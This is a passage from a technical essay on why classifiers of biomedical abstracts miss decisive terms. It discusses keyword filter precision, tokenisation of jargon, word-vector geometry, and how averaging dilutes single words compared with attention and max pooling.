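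The measure of success was the share of abstracts that reviewers could leave unread while still finding 95% of the relevant ones, minus the share they would save by reading in random order. The extra bags raised it on 15 of the 20 collections, though on two of those the gain disappears when the figures are rounded. The average rose modestly, from 43.2% to 44.8% on 15 reviews of drugs and from 77.9% to 78.2% on the other five collections. The largest gain was on a review of triptans, a group of migraine drugs, where the saving rose from 40.6% to 51.2%.

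The word "reduce" in the triptans review shows where the gains come from. It appeared in 102 abstracts, 39 of them relevant, a precision of 0.38. In eight abstracts it appeared in a passage marked as an outcome, and seven of those were relevant, a precision of 0.87. However, counting only those passages misses 32 of the 39 relevant abstracts. "Reduce" is also a favourable example, because the researchers listed only words that passed a statistical test for being more precise in their role.

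Errors in the marking limit what this method can achieve. On test abstracts, the network found only 62% of the words describing the population and 47% of those describing an intervention. The categories also don't separate a study's own population from one in an earlier study. *PICO entity extraction for preclinical animal literature* describes a simple way to reduce that problem. Its annotators marked 400 abstracts on animal experiments but mostly skipped statements of background, objectives and conclusions, because these might refer to other work.

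### The two probabilities behind a rule

A rule-like cue needs a precision, P(class | word), close to one, while its coverage, P(word | class), can be modest.

Take 1,000 invented abstracts, of which 280 are T3/T4, about the same share as in the 2017 data. Suppose "meta-analysis" occurs in 42 of the 280. In 36 of these it describes the study, and in six it refers to earlier work. Among the other 720 abstracts it occurs in 18: six are meta-analyses of basic research, which are T0 under item 9, and twelve cite an earlier meta-analysis. Then

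P(T3/T4 | word) = 42/60 = 0.70

P(word | T3/T4) = 42/280 = 0.15

If the classifier could ignore abstracts that only cite a meta-analysis, it would be left with 36 correct abstracts and six wrong ones. Precision would rise to 0.86, and coverage would fall slightly, to 0.13. The remaining errors come from the checklist, not from roles, and only information about what the meta-analysis pooled could remove them.

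Precision also depends on how common the class is. By Bayes' rule,

P(class | word) = P(word | class) · P(class) / P(word)

If only 28 of the 1,000 abstracts were T3/T4 and the word stayed as frequent within each group as before (15% of T3/T4 abstracts and 2.5% of the others), it would occur in about four T3/T4 abstracts and 24 others. Its precision would drop from 0.70 to about 0.15. A keyword rule that works on a balanced training set can therefore fail on a collection where the class is rare, even if authors use the word in the same way.

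### How accurate keyword filters are

Librarians have measured these quantities for many search filters, though rarely both on the same records. For animal research, the results of Askin and colleagues imply that 96 to 98% of the records removed by the heading filter were non-human, by a strict standard. Coverage is harder to measure. *Enhancing search efficiency by means of a search filter* describes a PubMed filter designed to find every record in which laboratory animals are mentioned or used. Its developers did not calculate its true coverage, because that would have required judging large parts of PubMed by hand. Instead, they compared it with PubMed's built-in animal filter.

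Matching more specialised terms can be unreliable. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* includes a baseline that looks for the names of mouse strains in descriptions of genomics experiments. Its average recall was 0.70, but its average precision was only 0.32, and it labelled 6% of the experiments entirely correctly. Chemical names have a similar problem. In *Automated annotation of chemical names in the literature with tunable accuracy*, more than 70% of the headings that matched words in the text were ones indexers had not assigned to the article. In most cases the match was part of another term, such as a protein name, or the chemical was only a reagent or a comparison.

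For reviews, Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2021), in *Development of an efficient search filter to retrieve systematic reviews from PubMed*, measured the precision of individual title phrases. They excluded records that PubMed's own systematic review filter already finds and checked how many of the rest were systematic reviews, using a random sample for the larger sets.

| Phrase in the title | Records found | Precision |
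|---|---|---|
| "Umbrella review" | 273 | 96.7% |
| "Systemic review" | 538 | 87.7% |
| "Meta-analysis" and variants, or the meta-analysis tag | 76,522 | 84.8% |
| "Systematic search" | 210 | 20.9% |
| "Systematic synthesis" | 65 | 15.4% |

"Systematic synthesis" does badly because most of the articles it finds are about making chemicals. "Systemic review" does well even though it is almost certainly a mistake for "systematic review". The 84.8% for "meta-analysis" is the share of articles that are systematic reviews. Some genuine meta-analyses are not systematic reviews, so the figure doesn't show that authors misuse the word in the other 15% of cases. It also isn't the precision for T3/T4, because a systematic review of basic research would count as correct here but belong to T0 under the checklist. The claim about A1 depends on the precision for T3/T4, which nobody seems to have measured.

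Coverage varies even more than precision. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues searched the titles of 14,459 articles from the *Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews*, a journal devoted to such reviews, for "systematic review" and similar phrases. Only 19 titles (0.13%) contained one. When they searched the abstracts for a combination of ordinary phrases, such as the name of a literature database together with "selection criteria", they found 98.9% of the articles. Most of these articles are systematic reviews that lack the phrase in their titles, and a human reader would recognise them from the description of the method.

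*An optimal search filter for retrieving systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Lee, Dobbins and colleagues, 2012) shows how a rare class can lower precision. The team needed reviews of public health interventions for an online registry, and only 207 of about 1.17 million MEDLINE articles from 2004 and 2005 qualified. Their filter searched for four cues: "systematic review", the name MEDLINE, the tag for meta-analyses, and "intervention" in the title. It found 186 of the 207 (90%) and wrongly selected only about 1% of the other articles. But there were so many other articles that this 1% made up most of the 13,260 records returned, and precision was 1.4%.

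Most of the other filters tested on MEDLINE had a precision below 2%, and the best reached 2.1% but missed more than half of the relevant reviews. The word "meta-analysis" alone would not have been enough either, because fewer than half of the intervention reviews in the registry were meta-analyses.

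## How a technical term becomes a vector

A classifier works with vectors rather than the words a coder reads. Software splits the text into tokens, then looks up or computes a vector for each one. A term can lose much of its meaning at either step, even when it is enough to determine the label, as "mice" is for article A2.

### Hyphens and missing words

Major and colleagues mention that removing punctuation turned "can't" into "can t", so it probably also turned "meta-analysis" into "meta analysis", two words with two vectors. "Analysis" does little to identify the type of study, since most research abstracts report an analysis. "Meta" is more useful, because medical abstracts rarely use it outside this term. Software that deletes the hyphen without leaving a space produces "metaanalysis", which is as specific as the original but much rarer.

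The processed text also has to match the vocabulary of the vectors. Major and colleagues did not know exactly how the creators of the five ready-made sets had treated punctuation, capitals and digits. If a set contains "meta-analysis" with its hyphen, the separate words "meta" and "analysis" in an abstract will never match that entry. In fastText's published code, a word with no pretrained vector keeps its random starting numbers if it occurs in the training abstracts, and has no vector at all if it first appears in a test abstract. A missing entry could have hurt A1, but it is unlikely to explain A2, since any set trained on biomedical text must contain "mice".

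FastText can get around the problem by building vectors from spelling. It marks the beginning and end of a word and collects every string of three to six characters (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, 2016). For "where", the three-character strings are "<wh", "whe", "her", "ere" and "re>" (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). Each string has its own vector, as does the whole word, and the word's final vector is the sum of all of these.

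This scheme lets fastText give "metaanalysis" a sensible vector even if the word never appeared in its training text, because 22 of the word's 42 strings of three to six characters also occur in "analysis" and six in "meta". The scheme works badly for "mice", which shares no strings with "mouse" but shares three of its ten ("ice", "ce>" and "ice>") with "price". Common words appear in enough training examples to make up for this.

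Bojanowski and colleagues compared the similarity of word vectors with human ratings. Adding character strings to ordinary skip-gram raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.47 for rare English words but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.71 for common ones. It also raised accuracy on English analogy questions about grammar from 70.1% to 74.9%, but lowered accuracy on those about meaning from 78.5% to 77.8%.

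Major and colleagues argue that a restricted vocabulary is not a critical issue because fastText can construct missing vectors in this way. But only two of their eight sets of vectors came from fastText. The other six have vectors only for whole words, not for the strings within them, so they cannot be used to construct missing vectors this way.

### Cutting jargon into pieces

Transformers largely avoid out-of-vocabulary words by including pieces of words in the vocabulary as well as whole words. *Specialised or Generic?* (Warr, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes byte pair encoding, the usual way to build such a vocabulary. The method starts with single characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a corpus into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The tokeniser then splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. Frequent words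 end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces, so the result depends heavily on the corpus used to build the vocabulary.

BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 units comes from Wikipedia and books. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) compares it with the vocabularies of SciBERT and the paper's own model, PubMedBERT. SciBERT's comes from biomedical and computer science papers, and PubMedBERT's comes from PubMed abstracts alone.

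| Term | BERT | SciBERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | whole | whole | whole |
| hypertension | hyper-tension | whole | whole |
| lymphoma | l-ym-ph-oma | whole | whole |
| naloxone | na-lo-xon-e | nal-oxo-ne | whole |
| acetyltransferase | ace-ty-lt-ran-sf-eras-e | acetyl-transferase | whole |

Of the 17 terms they list, BERT keeps six whole and PubMedBERT keeps all 17, though they presumably chose the terms to show this difference. Hisch and Wang (2024), in *Using LLMs to label medical papers according to the CIViC evidence model*, report that BERT splits the leukaemia drug imatinib into "im atin ib" and also splits "randomized". A biomedical vocabulary doesn't prevent this for newer terms. Hisch and Wang print an abstract as tokenized by a model with such a vocabulary, and the drug ivosidenib appears as "iv oside ni b". Words in that abstract are also split at every hyphen,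 so "meta-analysis" would become at least three tokens.

A piece like "na" or "ib" occurs in many unrelated words, so its starting vector contains little about the drug. The attention layers have to assemble the meaning from the pieces and their neighbours, and they seem to do this fairly well. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023), in *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*, built a tokeniser that cuts biomedical words closer to their meaningful parts, such as "nephr" for kidney. Its F1 score against human segmentations was 48.5, compared with 19.2 for PubMedBERT's tokeniser. They then pretrained two otherwise equivalent models, one with each tokeniser. On five tests that involved finding disease, chemical and gene names, the models' scores differed by 0.7 points or less, and the model with the new tokeniser did not always score higher.

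Gu and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained PubMedBERT with BERT's vocabulary and with a PubMed vocabulary. When pretraining masked whole words, the PubMed vocabulary raised the average benchmark score from 80.0 to 81.2, but about three quarters of that gain came from a single question set with 140 test items. On the benchmark's only document classification task, the PubMed vocabulary scored 0.6 points higher with whole-word masking and 1.4 points lower when pretraining masked word pieces separately.

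Warr and colleagues tested how vocabulary affects models that summarise radiology reports. They scored the summaries on which diseases they mentioned, using F1 averaged over the diseases. Without pretraining, models with a vocabulary built from the reports scored higher than models with a general one, at 0.51 against 0.40 on chest X-rays and 0.48 against 0.40 on CT scans. After pretraining on PubMed abstracts, the gap disappeared on CT scans (0.56 against 0.57) but hardly changed on X-rays (0.52 against 0.42). Pretraining can therefore teach a model what the fragments mean together, though not reliably.

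*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that large language models, too, generally do better when the tokeniser splits no words in the input. The comparison at best suggests that splitting hurts performance, because split words are also rarer, and rare words are harder anyway.

Splitting words into pieces probably matters little for "mice" and "meta-analysis". "Mice" is common enough to be a single token in most vocabularies, and "meta" and "analysis" are ordinary pieces. Splitting matters more for the names of mouse strains or new drugs.

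### Words that fill the same slot

A word that isn't split into pieces can still have an unhelpful vector. Word2vec learns by predicting neighbouring words, and "mice" and "patients" both fit into sentences such as "the drug lowered blood pressure in ...". The two words are therefore close to interchangeable for word2vec, even though they point to opposite labels for someone assigning translational stages.

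Major and colleagues describe this danger with an example from outside medicine. "Angry", "sad" and "happy" all fit into "I felt ...", so word2vec may place them close together. This would hinder a classifier that has to recognise emotions, but not one with an unrelated task. Similarly, the closeness of "mice" and "patients" would do no harm, and might even help, if the task were to sort abstracts by disease. Major and colleagues do not return to this point when they discuss A2, although it is an obvious candidate for an explanation.

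Words with opposite meanings can have neighbouring vectors. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) examined vectors from GloVe, a method that learns from counts of which words occur together. The nearest neighbours of "east" included "west", "north" and "south", and those of "expensive" included "pricey" and "inexpensive". *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) attributes this to antonyms fitting almost anywhere a synonym would.

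Mrkšić and colleagues propose a remedy called counter-fitting, which adjusts finished vectors to match known synonyms and antonyms. After this adjustment, the neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". The method would be hard to apply to translational stages, because "mice" and "patients" are opposites only under the coders' checklist and no dictionary lists them as antonyms.

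Close vectors still differ, however. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) shows that word2vec, GloVe and especially fastText vectors contain information that separates antonyms to some extent. The vectors for "mice" and "patients" must also differ somewhere, because "mice" appears near words that "patients" rarely does, such as "knockout" and "wild-type". Major and colleagues don't report how far apart the two vectors were in any of the eight sets.

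### How far apart two scores can be

The distance matters because it limits what a linear classifier can do with fixed vectors. Such a classifier scores a word by the dot product of its vector with the weights w. For two words with vectors u and v, the difference in score is

w·u − w·v = w·(u − v) = ‖w‖ ‖u − v‖ cos θ

The double bars stand for length, and θ is the angle between w and the difference u − v. A cosine is never above 1, so the two scores can differ by at most the length of w times the distance between u and v.

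Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with "patients" at (2.0, 1.0) and "mice" at (2.3, 1.4). The distance between them is 0.5.

| Weights w | Length of w | Score of "mice" | Score of "patients" | Difference | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 23 | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| (8, −6) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

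In the invented bag-of-words classifier at the start, "mice" had a weight of 5.0 and "patients" a weight of zero. To reproduce that difference here, w must have a length of at least 10. If its length is exactly 10, it must point in the direction from "patients" to "mice", as (6, 8) does. The vector (8, −6) has the same length but gives both words the same score.

Large weights can also widen the gaps between other words' scores, whether or not the labels justify it. If "placebo" is at (1.4, 0.2), the weights (6, 8) give it a score of 10, ten points below "patients". Many training methods also penalise large weights. FastText has no such penalty by default, but the 2017 collection was small, so the weights had few training steps in which to grow.

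A bag of words doesn't have this problem because every word has its own axis. With "mice" at (1, 0) and "patients" at (0, 1), the weights (5, 0) produce the same difference of five points without changing any other word's score. The abstracts in the 2017 study contain 4,054 different words. If the custom vectors were held fixed, training could set the scores of at most 200 words independently, and those scores would determine the other 3,854.

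A classifier on fixed vectors can learn that "mice" means T0, but the rule makes it handle other words worse. The 2017 vectors could probably change a little during training, so this limit was not quite as strict for them.

### Rare words

All of this depends on pretraining giving the word a sensible vector, which it often doesn't do for rare words. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) tracked word vectors during pretraining. Training completely reshaped the vectors of frequent words, while those of most rarer words stayed correlated with their random starting values. Each occurrence moved a rare word's vector further than a common word's, but there were too few occurrences to erase the starting values. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a further handicap: weight decay, a routine penalty on large parameters, affects rare tokens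 disproportionately, and the average training loss does not reveal this effect.

The effect shows up in tests of meaning. In one version of its test, *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that a model with one vector per word did no better than chance on words that had appeared only once in its training text. Models that read words or pieces of words did better on meaning, while models that read single letters did better on grammar. fastText's character strings showed much the same pattern. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested a range of language models and found that all of them assigned lower probabilities to grammatical sentences as the words in them became rarer.

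This is a problem for a classifier because rare words often contribute more to a sentence's meaning than common ones, as *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) points out. But rarity is a poor explanation for A1 and A2, at least with the custom vectors, because both "mice" and "meta" must occur often enough in the abstracts used to train those vectors. Rarity is a more serious concern for cues such as "umbrella review".

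### Pretraining on biomedical text

If classifiers miss these words because their vectors are poor, training on text from the relevant field might produce better ones. This made little difference in the 2017 study, but the gains with transformers are somewhat larger.

*BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) continued the pretraining of ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, on a corpus of 53.5 billion tokens of biomedical papers and clinical notes. The resulting model kept ModernBERT's general vocabulary of 50,368 units, which is larger than BERT's. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) compared this model with others on 11 English biomedical tasks. ModernBERT averaged 74.9, and BioClinical ModernBERT and the much older PubMedBERT both averaged 77.0. The paper's own best model, whose pretraining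 temporarily switched from filling gaps to predicting the next token, averaged 78.7.

The table shows F1 scores for classifying abstracts. The hallmarks of cancer are traits that tumours share, and the task is to decide which of them an abstract concerns. The studies average their scores differently, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Study | General model | Biomedical model |
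|---|---|---|---|
| Hallmarks of cancer | Gu and colleagues | BERT, 80.2 | PubMedBERT, 82.3 |
| Level of clinical evidence | Hisch and Wang | BERT, 81.3 | PubMedBERT, 82.1 |
| Hallmarks of cancer | Touchent and de la Clergerie | ModernBERT, 66.6 | PubMedBERT, 71.0 |
| Hallmarks of cancer | Touchent and de la Clergerie | ModernBERT, 66.6 | BioClinical ModernBERT, 67.0 |

Biomedical pretraining raises scores in every row, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. PubMedBERT, from 2020, still had the highest score on the hallmarks of cancer task of all the models Touchent and de la Clergerie tested. Its specialised vocabulary may be one reason, but its training text and design also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

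Touchent and de la Clergerie found that changing the pretraining task helped less in English than in French. They think this is because ModernBERT had probably already been trained on biomedical papers, while its French counterpart had not. If so, "general" and "biomedical" models are becoming harder to distinguish. These scores, like the AUCs of 2017, don't show whether a classifier used the decisive word.

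### Vectors that depend on the sentence

A transformer's attention mixes the surrounding text into each word's vector, so "mice" gets a different vector when it names a study's subjects than when it names an exclusion criterion. In principle, this lets a classifier respond to the word's role as well as its meaning.

The limit on score differences also applies to the final linear layer of a fine-tuned model, where the inputs are summary vectors of whole documents. Fixed word vectors keep the distances set by pretraining, but fine-tuning can move the summary vectors of mouse studies and patient studies apart before the final layer scores them. A modest w may then be enough to separate them.

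Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues show how context can compensate for a poorly split word. PubMedBERT's tokeniser splits "neuromodulation" into "neuromod" and "ulation". When they averaged the starting vectors of these pieces, the word's nearest neighbours included "immunomodulation", which has the same ending but concerns the immune system. When they used the model's summary vector instead, the neighbours included "neuroexcitation" and "neuroregulation", even though the tokeniser splits both at different points. They give only a handful of examples, but these fit their finding that better splits hardly improved the scores.

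Rare words remain a problem even when their vectors depend on context. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) examined models that predict a token by searching a large store for similar contexts. For most tokens that had occurred about 1,000 times or fewer in pretraining, the right token was not among the 1,024 nearest results. The vectors of rare tokens were scattered among those of other tokens.

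Context-sensitive vectors can also fail to capture a plainly stated fact. Touchent and de la Clergerie inserted an invented medical fact into French biomedical documents of 512 to 8,192 tokens, froze the models, and tested whether a simple classifier could detect the fact from the summary vector. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 51.6% of the time with a model pretrained only to fill in missing tokens, and 62.2% with one that had also learned to predict the next token.

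## How one word is lost when a document is averaged

Even a good vector for "mice" reaches a fastText classifier only as part of an average. For a document of L words, the classifier computes the score

z = (1/L) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·x_L) + b

Each product w·x is one word's score, here called its push towards the class, and b is a constant, the bias.

### One word against 249

Suppose an abstract has 250 words and the classifier for T0 has a bias of zero. "Mice" occurs once and has a push of +3. Each of the other 249 words has a push of −0.02, too small to count as a cue, but together they add up to −4.98. The total is −1.98 and the average is −0.008, so the classifier does not assign T0, even though the push from "mice" is 150 times as strong as that from any other word.

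In an abstract of 150 words, the +3 from "mice" would have narrowly outweighed the −2.98 from the other words. A second mention would also have reversed the decision in the longer abstract, with +6 against −4.96. Reports of mouse experiments probably use the word several times as a rule, so dilution should mainly affect abstracts that mention the animals once and then describe the results. Major and colleagues do not report how often "mice" occurs in A2.

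Dividing by L does not change the sign of the total, so with a bias of zero, a plain sum would have led to the same decision. Dilution also does not always leave a classifier unsure. The score of −0.008 corresponds to a probability of 0.498, but if training made w 500 times longer, every push would grow by the same factor and the probability would drop to 0.02. The classifier would then be confidently wrong for the same reason.

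A positive bias could correct the abstract's classification. With a bias of 0.015, the mouse study scores +0.007, and an abstract with 250 words at −0.02 and no mention of mice still scores −0.005. But this works only if the other words' average contribution is nearly the same in every abstract, because replacing one ordinary word with "mice" raises the overall average by just 0.012. If the other words' average varies by more than that between abstracts, no bias can separate all the mouse studies from the rest.

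A bag-of-words classifier can avoid much of this background by setting the weights of irrelevant words to zero. In a classifier on word vectors, a word contributes nothing only if its vector is at right angles to w, so practically every word affects the score. This may partly explain why logistic regression did best on T0 in 2017.

### How length weakens the signal

The example is harsh because all 249 words push the same way. If their pushes are random, they partly cancel out. The average of L independent pushes with a standard deviation of σ has a standard deviation of σ/√L. If a decisive word occurs R times and has a push of s, it raises the average by about Rs/L. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

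(Rs/L) / (σ/√L) = Rs / (σ√L)

With s = 3, σ = 0.2 and a single mention, the ratio is 3.0 in a text of 25 words and 0.95 in a text of 250. Making the text ten times longer reduces the ratio to about a third.

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, prove what this means for the best classifier of each kind. In their model, an input consists of L token vectors. These are all random noise in a negative example, while in a positive example R of them also contain a fixed signal vector multiplied by a strength θ, at positions that change from one example to the next. The researchers had medical scans in mind, where a small lesion can appear anywhere, but the model also fits a telltale word in an abstract.

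With the best possible weights, the error of the averaged classifier depends only on the ratio θR/√L and on how common positive examples are. If half of the examples are positive, the error is Φ(−ratio/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A ratio of 3.0 gives an error of 7%, and a ratio of 0.95 gives 32%. As the ratio approaches zero, the classifier becomes no better than one that always picks the more common class. Even if every position has its own weights, the required signal strength still grows with √L, because the signal's position changes from one document to the next.

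Barnfield and colleagues compare this with a simplified form of attention, which gives each token x a weight proportional to exp(βx·q), where q is a learned vector and β controls how sharply the weights differ. The weights add up to one. If q is zero, all weights are equal and the result is the plain average. If q points in the direction of the signal, the tokens that contain the signal get larger weights. For a fixed R and very long inputs, this classifier can reach zero error once θ exceeds √(2 ln L) by some fixed proportion.

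The threshold makes sense because the largest of L random draws from a standard normal distribution is about √(2 ln L). A signal stronger than that exceeds even the largest noise token, so attention can put almost all of its weight on the signal's token. The table shows how differently the two requirements grow when only one token contains the signal and half of the examples are positive.

| Number of tokens L | Strength needed for a 5% error with averaging | Attention threshold, √(2 ln L) |
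|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 250 | 52 | 3.3 |
| 2,500 | 164 | 4.0 |
| 25,000 | 520 | 4.5 |

The threshold for attention is exact only in the limit of long inputs, so a real classifier would need somewhat more strength than the last column shows. Attention's advantage also depends on the weights having to add up to one. When Barnfield and colleagues replaced the exponential weights with a function that scores each token separately, the required strength again grew with √L.

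### Attention has to learn what to look for

The results so far assume that the best q is already known. Barnfield and colleagues also analysed how training finds it when the number of examples is comparable to the length of the vectors. This is roughly true of the 2017 study, which had about 430 training abstracts and custom vectors of 200 numbers.

All weights start at zero. The first training step changes w but leaves q at zero, so the model still averages all tokens equally, and w picks up only a faint trace of the signal, proportional to 1/√L. The second step uses this trace to turn q towards the signal, so attention begins to favour the right tokens after two steps. With more examples, q lines up with the signal more closely.

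But q can also turn in the opposite direction, depending on the step sizes, the share of positive examples and other settings, so that the informative tokens get less weight than the rest. If q is poorly aligned because of too few examples or bad settings, the attention classifier can have a higher error than plain averaging. Replacing fastText with an attention layer trained from scratch on the same few hundred abstracts therefore might not have fixed A2.

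Real abstracts also differ from the model in ways that affect both kinds of classifier:

- The background isn't independent noise. Words in an abstract share a topic and a style, so their pushes tend to add up instead of cancelling out. When an abstract is written like a clinical trial, this makes dilution worse than the √L formula predicts.
- The background can also help. Many mouse studies contain other signs of laboratory work, such as "knockout" or "wild-type", and an average benefits from all of them. This is probably why the 2017 classifiers ranked T0 abstracts so well overall.
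- Negative examples can contain the signal. In the theory, a single signal token proves that the example is positive, whereas "mice" can also appear in a trial report that cites earlier work.

### When a single token fixes the answer

In *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression*, Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) study a task closer to a coder's rule. The correct output is a number that depends on exactly one token, whose position changes from text to text. Two hidden directions define the task. One identifies the relevant token, and the other determines the answer once that token is found.

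They illustrate this with a question followed by an answer, where the task is to judge the sentiment of the answer alone and ignore any sentiment in the question. The different roles of "mice" present a similar problem. Attention can tell these roles apart only if the token's vector encodes its role, and a fixed word vector doesn't.

Marion and colleagues derive the error of the best linear predictor that receives all L tokens side by side. If the informative token is equally likely to be in any position and has variance γ², this predictor explains γ²/(γ² + L − 1) of the predictable variation in the answer. With γ² = ½, as in one of their simulations, that is 33% for two tokens, 5% for ten and 0.2% for 250. For long texts, the predictor is hardly better than always guessing zero.

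The formula also applies to averaging. When all positions are equally likely, the best linear predictor uses the same weights at every position, so it is a plain average multiplied by a constant.

A simplified attention predictor comes close to the lowest possible error on this task if the vectors are much longer than the text. Marion and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, finds both hidden directions from certain starting points, and in their simulations it also found them from random ones. They list as limitations that all texts have the same length, the tokens are independent, and only one token matters. The informative token is also much easier to detect than in the model of Barnfield and colleagues, because its difference from the others grows with the length of the vectors.

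*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of attention on texts of varying length. Softmax attention, the usual kind, uses exponential weights like those in the model of Barnfield and colleagues. Linear attention weights each token by one plus its match with the learned direction. With the best settings, softmax attention has the lowest error that any method can achieve on this task.

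The error of linear attention depends on what distinguishes the informative token. In one version of the task, the informative token is the one that best matches a hidden direction. On a scale where always guessing zero has an error of 1, linear attention has a calculated error of about 0.66 for ten tokens and 0.96 for 250, while softmax attention has none. In another version, a fixed shift marks the informative token. Both errors approach zero as the shift grows, but softmax attention's falls exponentially, while linear attention's falls only in inverse proportion to the strength of the signal. So a method without softmax can find a decisive token if the token stands out enough.

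Linear attention does even worse when lengths vary, because its weights don't add up to a fixed total. With limited training data, softmax attention is no longer optimal, but it still had a lower error than linear attention in every setting that Duranthon and colleagues tested. They also reproduce earlier results from language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, in which designs without softmax attention did about as well on general language tests but consistently worse at retrieving one fact from a long text. This fits the theory, although these models differ in much more than the attention formula.

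Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, prove that a network without attention can average a few selected tokens only if the width of its first layer grows in proportion to the length of the text. For a transformer, the width grows only with the logarithm of that length. However, the input in this task includes the positions to select, whereas a classifier has to find the position of "mice" from the words themselves.

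### Average, maximum or attention

Max pooling is another way to keep one word from disappearing. For each position in the word vectors, it keeps the largest value from any word in the text. Suppose "mice" has 2.3 in some position and no other word exceeds 1.0. The pooled vector then has 2.3 there, whether the text has 25 words or 2,500. But if another word has 2.4 there, the value from "mice" is discarded. A passing mention also counts as much as ten mentions.

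*Baseline Needs More Love* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared average and max pooling on plain word vectors. Average pooling was more accurate on four of five document collections, though never by much more than a percentage point. The average document length in these collections ranged from 43 to 152 words. Joining the average and the maximum into one longer vector beat both methods on all five. Max pooling did better on two collections of sentence pairs where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, scoring 83.8% to average pooling's 82.3% on SNLI. Average pooling did better on all five collections of short single sentences.

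When Shen and colleagues trained word vectors from scratch with max pooling, most of the vectors' values ended up close to zero. This suggests that the classifier relied on a few key words, as a coder's rule would require. Max pooling did not make the classifier more accurate overall, presumably because the topic of a news article or the verdict of a restaurant review rarely depends on one word.

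Average pooling also had better conditions in these experiments than in 2017. Shen and colleagues either updated the word vectors during training or passed them through an additional trainable layer, and the document collections had at least 120,000 training texts. With that much data, training can shift an important word's vector far enough that the word still noticeably affects the average.

Average pooling did worse in Gong, Qiu and colleagues (2018), *Information Aggregation via Dynamic Routing for Sequence Encoding*. They ran the word vectors through a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word, and pooled its outputs. The table shows accuracy in per cent on reviews from Yelp and the film site IMDB, and on single sentences from film reviews (SST).

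| Collection | Average length in words | Average pooling | Max pooling | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp 2013 | 189 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| Yelp 2014 | 197 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 61.5 |
| IMDB | 395 | 39.1 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| SST, five classes | 18 | 46.2 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| SST, two classes | 19 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 86.4 |

Gong and colleagues attribute the low scores of average pooling to dilution, in which the many "boring" words in a long text weaken the few that matter. Their results support this only partly. Max pooling beat average pooling by 2.0 points on the longest texts, but also by 1.8 points on sentences of fewer than 20 words, and by only 0.4 and 0.6 points on the Yelp reviews. If dilution were the main cause, the lead should have grown steadily with length. Attention's large lead on IMDB is also hard to interpret, because on the three document collections the attention model pooled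 the words in each sentence and then pooled the sentences, while the other two models apparently did not.

### Why averaging often works in current models

Many text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search or classification, still use average pooling. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) examines why this doesn't do more damage, and its answer is the main objection to treating dilution as a general explanation for missed words.

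An average records where the centre of a text's token vectors lies but not how they are spread around it. Two quite different texts could therefore end up with almost the same vector. Hara and colleagues measure this loss for a pair of texts as

loss = (1 − d_centre) · d_spread

Here d_centre is the distance between the two averages and d_spread is the difference between the two spreads, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is high when the averages are close together but the spreads differ.

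They calculated this loss for 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. BERT, which was not trained to produce useful averages, had a mean loss of 0.396. Three embedding models built from BERT with contrastive fine-tuning had losses of 0.193, 0.029 and 0.018. Contrastive fine-tuning moves the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. Similar training lowered the loss for four of the five other embedding models, in two cases only slightly, and raised it from 0.242 to 0.313 for the fifth, all-MiniLM-L12-v2.

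The best models lose little information in averaging because all the tokens of a text end up with similar vectors. Attention mixes information from the whole text into every token, and by the last layer of the best model, GTE, each token's vector differs little from its neighbours'. If the fact that the study used mice has spread to all 250 tokens by then, averaging doesn't dilute it, and the calculation with one push of +3 against 249 of −0.02 no longer describes the model.

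However, the measure covers only what is lost in the averaging step. The earlier layers may already have dropped the word while mixing the tokens, and the measure would not detect that. A model that gave every token of every text the same vector would have a loss of zero. Models with a lower loss tended to score higher on a standard set of 41 tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.68. But the correlation comes from 12 models, several of which are versions of the same one, and a high score on those tasks doesn't show that a model preserves individual terms.

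### Single sentences in long texts

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* contains a theorem about averaging whole sentences. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) considers k sentence vectors of length 1 and relates their average distance from each other, C_pair, to their average distance from the pooled vector, C_mean:

C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) · C_pair)

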